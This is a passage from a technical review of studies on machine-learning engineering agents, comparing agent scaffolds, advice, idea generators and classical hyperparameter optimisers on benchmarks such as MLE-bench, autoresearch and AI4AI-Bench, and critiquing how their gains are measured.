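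The language model mattered at least as much as the scaffold. MLE-STAR won 42 medals with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 more than with Gemini 2.0 Flash. *MARS* (2026) reports that another scaffold, AIRA-dojo, had a medal rate of 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro on the 15 high-complexity tasks.

### Edit operations and search policy in AIRA-dojo

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, built AIRA-dojo to separate two parts of a scaffold. The operators are the edit operations, mostly prompts that tell the language model to draft, improve, debug or merge programs. The search policy chooses which program to work on next. AIDE's policy is greedy, which means that it improves the program with the best validation score so far. The main alternative they tried, Monte Carlo tree search, also returns to programs it has neglected. From a program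 *u*, it moves to the descendant *v* with the highest value of

*h*(*v*) = *Q*(*v*) + *c* √(log *N*(*u*) / (*N*(*v*) + *ε*))

Here *Q*(*v*) is the average score found at and below *v*, *N* counts visits, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. A larger *c* favours programs with few visits.

With AIDE's operators, changing *c* between 0, 0.25 and 0.75 made little difference, and an evolutionary policy didn't help either. Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators' prompts to request simple programs first and more complex ones later, and to encourage the model to reason at length. When improving a program, the model sees only earlier attempts to improve that program.

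With DeepSeek R1 and the greedy policy, the new operators raised the medal rate on the Lite tasks from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching to tree search as well raised it to about 47%, but the same switch had no effect with the old operators. The new operators therefore account for 5.7 of the roughly 7 points gained if they are added before tree search, and for the whole gain if they are added after it. Toledo and colleagues also emphasise that the operators and the search policy have to suit each other.

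Changing the environment made a larger difference than either. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of attempts in Chan and colleagues' original tests and 45.9% in AIRA-dojo. Toledo and colleagues credit the new environment, where agents can install their own software and use a powerful H200 processor, so better hardware may explain some of the gain.

None of these changes gave the agent a machine learning method it didn't already have. The new operators may have worked by getting it to try a wider range of known models, as Audran-Reiss and colleagues' experiment on variety suggests.

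### How validation scores mislead the agent

Toledo and colleagues tested how much agents lose by choosing their final program by validation score. They let the agents search as usual but submitted the program with the best test score instead. Medal rates rose by 9 to 11.6 points, more than the new operators had added. No real agent could gain this much, because the best test score is partly due to luck on the test data.

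Toledo and colleagues described the problem as overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later attributed it to the noise in scores that agents report themselves. When the researchers fixed the split and hid its labels, the agent reached an average percentile rank of 71.8 after 24 hours, against 56.8 when it scored itself. Percentile rank is

*P* = 100 × (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1)

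for an entry in place *R* among *N*. After 72 hours, the agent with fixed scoring had risen to 76.0, while the one that scored itself hadn't improved.

Choosing the final program on the data that guided the agent's search gave nearly the same result as choosing it on fresh data. If the agent had been memorising quirks of the search data, the first method would have worked much worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that true overfitting could still become a problem in longer searches.

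A single mistake can also raise the validation score while lowering the test score. In a competition to predict which passengers vanished from a fictional spaceship, MLE-STAR without its leak checker built features from the column it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. Dividing the validation gain among the agent's edits would therefore credit a harmful edit with a large improvement.

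### Advice from the winners of other competitions

Jin and colleagues tested what happens when an agent receives advice drawn from winners' write-ups and code in other competitions. Their benchmark, MLE-InsightBench, groups their 160 Kaggle competitions into 12 domains, such as medical images and time series, and holds out one competition from each as a test task. They checked that none of the other 148 was a later edition of a test task or reused its solutions. A second agent, MLE-InsightForge, extracted three types of advice from those 148:

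- **Domain advice** summarises good practice across a group of similar competitions.
- **Competition advice** describes the decisions that set the winners of one competition apart.
- **Improvement advice** pairs a problem that arose during development with the fix that solved it.

MLE-InsightForge could follow links in the write-ups, but Jin and colleagues blocked pages connected with the test tasks. The agent that attempted those tasks had no web search. It ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash for up to 12 hours and attempted each task six times with each kind of help.

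To combine tasks with different metrics, Jin and colleagues normalised each score *x* as

(*x* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

where *L* and *U* are the worst and best scores on that task among the runs with no advice or all three types. The average results were:

| Advice given | Normalised score | Rise over no advice (%) | Tasks with a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | – | – |
| Domain only | 0.595 | 96.9 | 9 of 12 |
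| Competition only | 0.608 | 101.4 | 8 of 12 |
| Improvement only | 0.611 | 102.1 | 8 of 12 |
| All three, full text | 0.673 | 122.8 | 11 of 12 |
| All three, most of it opened on demand | 0.676 | 123.9 | 11 of 12 |

The 123.9% average improvement depends heavily on the scale used. On a task about matching photographs of the same scene, the average raw score rose 67%, from 21.1 to 35.2, but the normalised score rose 681% because it started close to zero. The improvement across 11 tasks is more convincing than the size of the average.

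Each type alone produced about four fifths of the gain from all three. The separate gains add up to 0.91, but the combined gain was only 0.37, so their effects overlap a great deal. Jin and colleagues call the types complementary, which fits the seven tasks where the full set beat each type alone, but on average, adding the other two types to any one brought little further gain.

Their detailed example is a task to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels will produce and use. At prediction time, the latest actual production figures and customer data are two days old. In one run without advice, the agent built features from averages of data up to two hours before each forecast. Those data were available in validation but not in the test, and the average error rose from 29 in validation to 234 in the test. In a run with advice, the agent used only figures at least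 48 hours old, matched customer data to the dates they would become available, and predicted production per unit of installed capacity. Its validation error was slightly higher, at 32, but its test error was much lower, at 57.

The domain advice came from four competitions, none of them about energy. The useful lesson was to train a forecaster only on information it will have when it makes its forecasts, which is neither a new algorithm nor tuning.

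### Did the agents lack known practice or new ideas?

The agent improved on nearly every task when given advice drawn only from past solutions, which is good evidence that it had left a lot of established practice unused. But the experiment can't show that new ideas would have helped less, because no version of the agent received any. Comparisons with the human entrants suggest that the room to improve depends on the task. On the photograph-matching task, a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, averaged 42.8 without advice and 52.0 with it, and a gold medal required 43.34. On the one task where the full advice made no significant difference, neither GPT-6.1-Sol nor DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the median human score, with or without advice.

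It is also unclear whether the agent didn't know these practices or knew them but failed to apply them. The language model may have seen many of the write-ups in training. When most of the advice was available on demand, the agent always received the domain advice but only the titles and short descriptions of the rest. It opened a full text in only 19 of 72 runs, yet scored as well as when it received everything, so for the rest of the advice, brief reminders may have been nearly enough.

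A third possibility is that the advice made the agent try harder. With full advice it worked for about five hours per task instead of just under four, and its reasoning was more than three times as long. Jin and colleagues didn't give any agent a text of similar length without useful advice, so they can't separate the effect of extra effort from that of the content.

### An idea generator and two placebos

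*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests MLE-Ideator, a system in which one language model writes the code and can ask another for an idea when it gets stuck. The first test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles on the 22 low-complexity tasks, with results scaled so that 0 is the worst human score and 100 is the best. For comparison, two placebo versions replaced the second model with a fixed reply.

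| Reply to a request for help | Average score |
|---|---|
| No second model | 69.7 |
| A statement that it has no suggestions | 68.7 |
| "Keep improving the performance of your solution" | 75.0 |
| An idea from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1 |

Encouragement alone produced 5.3 of the 10.4 points of improvement, although Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call its effect small and conclude that the quality of the ideas drives the improvement. An agent that tends to stop after its first working program can gain a lot just by continuing, which could also explain some of Jin and colleagues' gains.

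They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to suggest ideas. They collected 1,000 situations from ten tasks in which the coding agent had asked for help. For each, Qwen proposed eight ideas and the coding agent tried to implement them. An idea received a reward of +1 if the score improved, 0 if it didn't or the code failed, and −1 if the reply had the wrong format. Training made ideas more likely if their reward was above their group's average.

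On 51 other tasks, Claude scored 50.6 alone, 53.2 with ideas from the untrained Qwen, 58.4 with ideas from the trained one, and 58.5 with ideas from a second copy of Claude. When Qwen3-8B wrote the code instead, the trained idea generator raised the score only from 25.4 to 29.8, so the value of an idea seems to depend on the model that implements it.

Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the ideas by type. The last column gives the share that improved the score, pooled across three idea generators. Most of the remaining ideas were about architecture.

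| Type of idea | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Improved the score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature engineering | 13.4 | 20.9 | 64.6 |
| Data preparation | 13.4 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| Training method | 32.4 | 27.5 | 51.1 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 7.3 | 6.6 | 48.3 |

Tuning was the least reliable type of idea, but any improvement counts as a success, however small. Tuning ideas may also come up when little else is left to try. In one example, the coding agent already had a strong program for recognising whales, and new loss function settings lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.21. The low share of tuning ideas is unsurprising because the prompt asked for an "algorithmic idea".

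The shift towards features and data explains little of the benefit of training. If each type of idea had kept the same success rate, the new mix would have raised the overall rate by only a little more than one percentage point. The trained model must mostly have learned to suggest better ideas within each type. The categories don't show whether any of these ideas were new, since "training method" covers both standard and invented loss functions. They also don't separate ensembling from other ideas.

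### Few runs and medal thresholds

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the MLE-STAR experiment, the ensembling stage added 6.0 percentage points to the medal rate, with a standard error of about 8.6 points if the two versions are treated as independent. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because both versions were tested on the same competitions and may have shared some programs, but four extra medals in 66 runs is still weak evidence. Brilliantov and colleagues tested several additions to a simple agent running GLM 5.2. Most appeared to help a little, but only one gain was statistically significant.

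Medals can also make a tiny difference look large. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition to spot cactuses in aerial photographs in which 150 teams have a perfect score of 1. An agent that scored 0.99996 ranked above almost 88% of entrants but won no medal. There, averaging a few models could take an agent from no medal to gold while hardly changing its predictions. But on a hard task, an agent could climb from the 5th to the 55th percentile without raising its medal rate.

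The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two systems. On a set of 30 competitions, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' best system had a higher average percentile rank than a rival called CobraAgent (81.5 against 72.7) but won medals in a smaller share of its attempts (72.2% against 78.9%).

### Ingredients that depend on each other

*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, illustrates why the losses from separate ablations can't simply be added. Its scaffold won medals in 70.2% of attempts on all 75 MLE-bench tasks. One mechanism lets the agent return to a saved state of its work, and another decides which training jobs get processor time. On the Lite tasks, the full system won 53 medals in 66 runs. It won 44 without the first mechanism, a loss of nine, and 46 without the second, a loss of seven.

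Both losses include the same three medals, from a competition on identifying plants from their leaves. The full system won a medal there in all three runs and neither reduced version won any, so adding the two losses would count those medals twice. The researchers didn't report a score with both mechanisms removed, which they would have needed to divide the gain between them.

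## Agents compared with automatic hyperparameter search

The Kaggle ablations mostly changed the agent's scaffold, so they couldn't measure how much an agent would have gained from tuning alone. A more direct test gives the agent's starting program to a classical optimiser, an automatic search that can change settings but not code. If the optimiser matches an agent that can rewrite the code, tuning is enough to explain the size of the agent's gain. On a small language model, the classical optimiser TPE did as well as an agent running Claude Opus 4.6.

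An agent that ties with the optimiser may have done something other than tuning, because two quite different programs can reach the same score. It can also beat the optimiser without inventing anything, by tuning more skilfully or by changing a setting that wasn't on the optimiser's list.

### Random search, TPE and CMA-ES

Random search draws each setting from its allowed range and ignores earlier results. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, splits past trials into those with the best scores and the rest. It estimates how common a configuration *x* is among the best trials, *l*(*x*), and among the rest, *g*(*x*), then tries one for which *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) is high. If learning rates near 0.03 are common among the best trials and rare among the others, TPE tries more of them. CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws configurations from a bell-shaped distribution,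 *x* ~ *N*(*μ*, *σ*²*C*). It moves the mean *μ* towards the best of them, then adjusts the step size *σ* and the matrix *C*, which describes which settings should change together. All three methods rely only on scores and use no information about what a learning rate does.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, drew wide attention in March 2026 with his autoresearch system. A coding agent edits *train.py*, a single file that trains a small GPT-style language model for five minutes, and keeps the edits that improve the score. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test task, lists what the agent may change: the architecture, the optimiser's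 behaviour, the training loop and all the settings. The agent may not change the data, the tokeniser or the evaluation code. It could therefore write a new training algorithm as well as tune settings.

In *'The Karpathy Loop'*, Kahn (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, which companies such as Google had used for years to search automatically for models and settings. Karpathy called the older architecture searches "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments.

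The published edits from another autoresearch run look a lot like tuning. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents running Claude Sonnet lowered the score from 0.99476 to 0.97769 with seven accepted edits. Halving the batch size accounted for 53% of the gain and removing one of the network's eight layers for another 11%, if each edit is credited with the improvement at the moment the agents made it. Both edits work because a smaller batch or network takes less time per update, so the program fits more updates into five minutes.

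### Nine methods on the same task

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on autoresearch: four classical methods, four that rely on a language model and one hybrid. The fourth classical method, SMAC, uses a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict which configurations will score well.

A script compiled the list of settings by collecting every variable in *train.py* that had a capitalised name and a plain number or piece of text as its value. It found 14: the network's depth, its width relative to depth, the size of its attention heads, its pattern of short- and long-range attention, two batch sizes, four learning rates, the weight decay and three numbers that shape the learning-rate schedule. The researchers chose the allowed ranges by hand. Only the code-editing agent could change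 anything outside this list.

Each method had 24 hours of training time on one H200 processor, enough for about 290 full five-minute runs, and the researchers ran each method with three random seeds. The default program scored about 0.991. The table gives each method's best score, averaged over the three seeds.

| Method | Language model | May change | Score | Standard deviation | Out of memory (%) |
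|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17 |
| Centaur (hybrid) | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15 |
| TPE | – | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11 |
| Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5 |
| SMAC | – | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36 |
| CMA-ES | – | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16 |
| Agent | Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12 |
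| Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3 |
| Random search | – | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56 |
| Agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1 |

TPE improved on the default by 0.0142 and the agent with Opus by 0.0140, so on this task tuning 14 settings helped about as much as all of the agent's changes to the code. TPE's improvement was considerably larger than those of the agents with Qwen and Gemini.

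Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to the classical methods but doesn't close it, even with Opus. Their figures don't show that a gap remains for Opus, however. Opus and TPE differ by 0.0002, and with three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019, so either could be ahead. Ferreira and colleagues have since added runs on their project page, for a total of five to eight per method, and a caveat about the results from the original three.

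Qwen did far better when it could edit code (0.9814) than when it could only choose values for the 14 settings (0.9904). TPE gained much more than either version of the agent by tuning only those settings, so the restricted agent failed because it searched them badly, not because it was limited to them. It settled early on a small region, and its proposals varied only about an eighth as much as those of random search. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict the scores of configurations, ran out of memory in 48% of trials, nearly as often as random search, even though its prompts included every earlier failure. CMA-ES and TPE soon moved away from configurations that crashed.

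The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage in some respects. They had no tools and couldn't read papers or documentation, and Ferreira and colleagues turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. The code-editing prompt also instructed the agent to prefer a small improvement from deleting code to a large one from adding complexity, which would discourage it from trying most new algorithms.

The researchers didn't sort the agents' edits by type, so the tie doesn't show what Opus changed. Other agents have done more than adjust numbers when improving small language models. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) prints edits from one autoresearch run. At iteration 14 the agent raised one of AdamW's averaging constants from 0.95 to 0.97, and at iteration 27 it replaced the network's normalisation layers with RMSNorm. The edits were varied for about 60 iterations, then became repetitive. In *Large Discovery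 Models* (2026), a Codex agent first enlarged the network, then added a sparse memory, a store of parameters of which the model consults only a few at a time, and finally ran a grid search over settings for the combination. RMSNorm is a standard component and sparse memories have a long history, so these runs are evidence of a wider search rather than of new algorithms.

### Centaur

Centaur, the hybrid that did best, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. In about 30% of trials, the language model receives this proposal, the current mean *μ*, step size *σ* and covariance matrix *C*, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It may then replace the proposal with its own configuration, and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the results of all trials, including those where the language model chose the configuration.

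In one run with Qwen3.5-27B, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch of 61 sequences. The language model changed these to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and 64 sequences, a power of two that suits the hardware. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The revised configuration got the best score of the run up to that point.

The language model supplied 6 of the 24 improvements in that run, which Ferreira and colleagues see as confirmation that it adds something CMA-ES lacks. But the model chose the configuration in 88 of the 275 trials, and 7% of those set a new best, compared with 10% of the trials where CMA-ES chose. The paper also doesn't report how much of the total gain came from the model's six improvements.

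The final scores are better evidence. With Qwen, Centaur beat CMA-ES by 0.0022, about the size of the standard error, but its three runs were far more consistent. With Opus, it beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error. With Qwen3.5-27B, letting the language model choose half of the configurations instead of 30% improved the score slightly, to 0.9746, but letting it choose 80% worsened the score to 0.9902, almost back to the default.

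Centaur can change only the 14 settings, so all of its gain comes from tuning, including any part due to the language model. It used the language model's knowledge of neural networks to choose better values. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which a statistical model of past trials informs the agent's decisions.

### When only a few trials are possible

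A budget of nearly 300 trials suits classical optimisers, which start with no knowledge and need many scores to learn from. Agents do better when trials are scarce. Yitao Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, had Claude Opus 4.6 propose changes on four tasks, three times each, and kept a change only if the validation score improved. On one task the agent wrote rules for diagnosing breast cancer. On the other three it chose settings:

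| Task | Default | Agent, mean (trials) | Best classical method (trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 16 settings, accuracy | 0.845 | 0.852 (about 8) | 0.855, random search (30) |
| Language model trained with LoRA, 8 settings, accuracy | 0.895 | 0.924 (about 9) | 0.922, TPE (20) |
| XGBoost on census data, 12 settings, AUC | 0.9292 | 0.9314 (about 13) | 0.9317, CMA-ES (50) |

The differences between the agent and the best classical method are too small to rank them, but the agent needed between a quarter and a half as many trials. Yitao Li emphasises that the agent's best XGBoost run tied with CMA-ES after about 15 trials instead of 50. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because its best run was one of three, which took about 39 trials in total.

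Most of the improvement came in the first round. In the LoRA task, the agent read the training logs, saw that the model was still improving when training stopped, and raised the learning rate fivefold along with several other changes. Validation accuracy rose by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points. The second round added 0.3 to 0.5 points, and later rounds did not help. Since the first proposal was close to the best the agent would find, more elaborate search strategies had little room to improve on it. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse configuration to escape a dead end, did no better than the simple rule on XGBoost and did worse on the cancer rules.

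The agent's strength seems to be making a good first guess. In the image task, two of the three runs arrived at identical values for all 16 settings, which would be very unlikely if the agent were exploring. CMA-ES, by contrast, found a good XGBoost configuration well outside the range the agent considered. Yitao Li concedes that the experiments can't distinguish reasoning about a task from remembering settings that worked for others.

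The agent also used information from the logs that a classical optimiser does not receive. The validation results showed that one class in the census data is about three times as common as the other, and the agent gave the rarer class about three times the weight. A simpler version, in which the language model received only past settings and scores, left the weights almost equal and reached an AUC of 0.9303. The logs may therefore account for about half of the agent's gain over the default.

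Some of these "settings" would count as standard components under the definitions used so far. The most valuable changes in the image task were switching from plain gradient descent to AdamW and from light image distortion to a published augmentation recipe. Both were predefined options, so any hyperparameter optimiser could have selected them.

### AgentHPOBench

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, measured tuning by agents on a larger scale. Their benchmark, released in July 2026, contains 30 research repositories in fields from graph learning to reinforcement learning. The agent sees the results and logs of a baseline run, then proposes five configurations one after another, with about a tenth of the original training budget for each. It can't edit the code. The score for a task is

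(*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

where *b* is the baseline's result, *a* the published one and *s* the result of the fifth configuration. Huai and colleagues limit each score to between −1 and 1, then average over the 30 tasks.

All three agents outscored the automatic search methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407, GPT-5.5 0.305 and the open model Qwen3-32B 0.148. Random search scored −0.034, TPE −0.113 and a variant of BOHB, which combines a method like TPE with early stopping of poor trials, 0.018. Agents therefore gained a good deal from tuning alone, but they weren't reliable, and even Claude finished at or below the baseline on 7 of the 30 tasks.

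The low scores of the classical methods are weak evidence of how well they tune. The benchmark uses the last configuration rather than the best, and for random search the last is just one random draw. In practice, anyone using random search would keep the best of the five. TPE usually makes its first several proposals at random too, so five trials may not be enough for it to start learning. The rule can also lower the score of an agent that finds a good configuration and then tries something bolder, but an agent can choose a safe configuration for its last attempt.

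Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.148 to 0.052 when Huai and colleagues withheld the results of its own proposals. It still had the baseline run, so it could achieve about a third of its gain with only that run and its prior knowledge. Claude and Qwen made much of their progress in their first two proposals, and Yitao Li's agent followed a similar pattern.

These results are consistent with the idea that a language model starts with good guesses and a classical optimiser catches up with or overtakes it after enough trials. The outcome of the test at the start of this section therefore depends on the budget. With only five trials, TPE would have fallen well short of Opus on autoresearch, and somebody could have concluded that the agent's gain required more than tuning.

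### Architecture in 10,469 experiments

The same month as the autoresearch comparison, Xiaoyi Li reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*. Li set out to challenge Nathani and colleagues' finding that agents mostly tune hyperparameters. Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on one task, recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores, and hyperparameters explained 6%.

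In every program, a pretrained network (the backbone) turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and a smaller network (the encoder) processed the resulting sequence. The agents chose from six backbones, five encoders, four ways of pooling the encoder's output, three losses and 300 combinations of training settings, for a total of 108,000 configurations. An automatic sweep then tried numerical settings close to those of promising configurations.

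The winning combination was V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video, with Zipformer, an encoder from speech recognition. Xiaoyi Li stresses that no human had proposed it. But both parts were published networks on the menu, each used for its usual purpose. The agents went beyond the menu once, when they joined the outputs of three backbones end to end. Their best program of this kind came tenth.

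The 94% comes from only 838 of the 10,469 experiments, because many had incomplete records and the calculation leaves out everything before a series of bug fixes. The figure also depends on how often the agents tried each combination. When Xiaoyi Li took ten experiments from each of 11 combinations of backbone and encoder, architecture's share fell to 50%. Among programs with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. Architecture's share therefore mostly reflects one decision, to use a backbone trained on video for a video task. The 100 best experiments all used V-JEPA 2, and 92 of the 100 worst used DINOv3, which was trained on still images. The remaining 6% includes the choice of loss and pooling and random variation, as well as tuning.

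### The bugs and the two sets of scores

People found and fixed four bugs between 25 and 27 February. The program had evaluated models on contaminated data and had processed videos differently in evaluation and training. For much of the campaign, it had also ignored the agents' choice of loss and used the same pooling method whatever they requested.

Architecture's share falls to 79% if the earlier experiments are included. This is expected, because the same architecture received different scores before and after a fix, which adds variance within each group, so it is reasonable to leave those experiments out. But the best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245 over the three days of fixes. The fixes could account for much of that gain, and a division between architecture and tuning doesn't include them. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile, because the 8,730 experiments affected by the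 contaminated data and the 3,003 completed after the last fix add up to more than 10,469 unless some were counted twice.

The paper's scores are inconsistent. They measure average precision, which is 1 when the program ranks every video of a collision above all the others. The paper gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, yet also reports that the agents reached 0.985 within 50 experiments after the fixes, and that random search reached 0.965. It describes all three as validation scores, but they can't be on the same scale, since random search would then have beaten the agents' best program. They most likely come from different evaluation procedures or different sets of videos, though the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

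The comparison of 0.985 with 0.965 may still be valid on its own scale, but the agents had a head start. By the time of the last fix, they had run thousands of experiments and settled on V-JEPA 2, while random search had no earlier results to build on. Xiaoyi Li also tested TPE, but only by letting it pick from experiments the agents had already run. It reached 0.987 after 50 picks, which doesn't show how it would have done with the full set of options.

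### How both March studies can be right

The two studies use the word "hyperparameter" differently. Ferreira and colleagues count the network's depth, width and attention pattern as hyperparameters because each is a value in a fixed program. Xiaoyi Li would be more likely to call these architecture choices. The labels can affect how a result is interpreted. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud processors, had Claude Code run about 910 autoresearch experiments, which lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. SkyPilot reported that the model's width mattered more than any single hyperparameter, but TPE could have changed the width too, since it was among the 14 settings.

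They also measured different things. TPE tied with Opus on the gain over the starting program, while the 94% is a share of the variance among all the trials. Poor backbones increase that variance. Tuning was still useful around promising configurations, since the automatic sweeps produced 7.6% of the experiments but 13% of the best 100.

The tasks also differed in how much room they left for better components. Autoresearch starts from a modern language model that already uses Muon, so an agent has few well-known improvements left to add. The dashcam agents spent their first ten days on backbones made for still images, although a much better backbone was available.

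None of this requires a new algorithm in either study. TPE can also choose a backbone from a list of six, since it accepts named options as well as numbers. Xiaoyi Li did not run TPE from scratch over the full space of 108,000 configurations with as many trials as the agents had. That comparison would have shown whether the agents used their knowledge of architectures to find anything that an automatic search would have missed.

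## Submissions sorted by whether they change the learning algorithm

Ferreira and colleagues' comparison showed how much an agent gained but not what it had changed, which two later studies examined. In August 2026, Chi and colleagues found that 54% of agents' submissions did not change the learning algorithm and that the rest scored higher on average. In October, *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that 92% of agents' experiments on recommender systems were ensembling, tuning or other routine engineering. Both studies also link algorithmic changes to larger gains, but that link is much weaker evidence of the changes' value than it looks.

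### Ten repositories and a rerun from scratch

In AI4AI-Bench, an agent has to improve the training algorithm in a working research repository. There are ten repositories, each covering a different family of algorithms. Eight train a model, by methods such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and machine unlearning. The other two do no training as supplied. One averages the weights of 72 image models, and the other prunes about 70% of a language model's weights in one pass.

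The agent has four hours on one B300 processor. It can edit anything in the repository and check its progress as often as it likes on a proxy metric that takes little compute. It then submits only its code. Chi and colleagues run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a fixed evaluator scores the last three saved models and keeps the best result. The agent never sees the final score, although the proxy and the final test share some data on some tasks.

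Each task has its own metric, so the researchers convert every result *x* to a common scale:

score = 0.1 × (*φ*(*x*) − *φ*₀) / (*φ*_b − *φ*₀), if *x* is no better than the baseline

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (*φ*(*x*) − *φ*_b) / (*φ*\* − *φ*_b), if *x* is better

Here *φ*₀ is the value for a model that has learned nothing about the task, *φ*_b is the value for the repository's own algorithm and *φ*\* is the optimum. *φ* usually leaves the metric unchanged, but for perplexity it takes the negative logarithm. One submission cut the pruned model's perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, whose logarithms are 3.98 and 2.79. The optimum is a perplexity of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the submission closed 1.19/3.98, or 30%, of the gap and scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

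Six language models at various levels of reasoning effort made 290 attempts, with an average score of 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of all the attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, which is worse than the code the agent started with. The agents had less room to improve than the distance to 1.0 suggests, because the optimum is often unattainable. For example, a perplexity of 1 would require predicting every word of the test text with certainty.

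### What 263 submissions changed

Chi and colleagues' distinction between hyperparameters and changes to the loss or the update rule needs more detail to be applied to code, so they defined eight families of change. Four concern how training is run: its length and how often it saves, the hyperparameters, which saved model to keep, and how many weights to train. The other four concern how the model learns: the loss, the supervision signal, the update rule and the data.

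A separate language model read the code changes in each submission and assigned them to families. A submission belonged to 3.13 families on average, and a single change in the second group was enough to count it as changing the learning procedure. The analysis left out Kimi K3, and 17 of the other 280 submissions contained no change that the model could classify. The rest divided as follows:

| Learning procedure | Submissions | Share (%) | Mean score |
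|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 141 | 53.6 | 0.126 |
| Changed | 122 | 46.4 | 0.226 |

The most common changes, in 253 submissions, were to training length or saving. This is weak evidence of what agents prefer, because the instructions that Chi and colleagues print for a reinforcement learning task tell the agent to make good use of the 12 hours. The repository's own code for that task finishes training in 46 minutes, so although the baseline had the same time limit, an agent could train for many times longer without changing the algorithm.

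Chi and colleagues don't report checking the labels against a person's or a second model's. For comparison, *Beneath the Diff* sorts agents' edits into nine types with a keyword-based program, and a language model separately labelled 200 of the edits. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.84, which is high, but the categories differ from those in AI4AI-Bench, so the result doesn't show that AI4AI-Bench's labels are reliable.

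Data is the most debatable of the eight families. Chi and colleagues count changes to the training data as changes to learning, although their introduction treats work on data as separate from algorithm design. Of the 21 submissions that changed the data, some also changed the loss, the supervision or the update rule. Excluding data would therefore leave at least 101 submissions that changed learning, or 38%. The AlgoPerf contest is a precedent for including data, since entrants may choose how to select training examples as part of their algorithm (*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*).

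### Known methods behind the highest scores

The only perfect scores came from a task in which a language model learns Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The repository's code trains the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The trained model solves 87 of 512 test boards. The most successful agents generated many boards, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. One also used DAgger, which lets the model play and adds the correct move for every position it reaches to the training data.

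Imitation learning and DAgger are both much older than the language models that used them here, so they are standard components by the definitions used so far. The recipe is also hard to reuse in other training runs because it relies on a program that can find the best moves, and no such program exists for most tasks people want a language model to do.

The large gains in pruning also came from familiar methods. One agent changed the rule for selecting weights, then trained the pruned model to imitate the unpruned one. Its first attempt had a perplexity of 572 because a bug had overwritten the first layer's input. Fixing the bug brought perplexity down to about 13, but much of the improvement may come from training the pruned model at all, which the original procedure doesn't do.

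For the weight-averaging task, an agent first cut the time to test each candidate average from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It then compared five methods and found that selecting models greedily and learning the weights by gradient descent performed almost equally well. Chi and colleagues conclude that agents mostly recover a competent default rather than design something better.

### How much of the effect of effort runs through the algorithm

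Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a language model thinks before it acts. The share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues attribute most of the increase in score to agents changing the algorithm more often.

The size of this effect can be estimated by holding the two group means fixed and changing only the mix of submissions:

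(0.64 − 0.08) × (0.226 − 0.126) = 0.056

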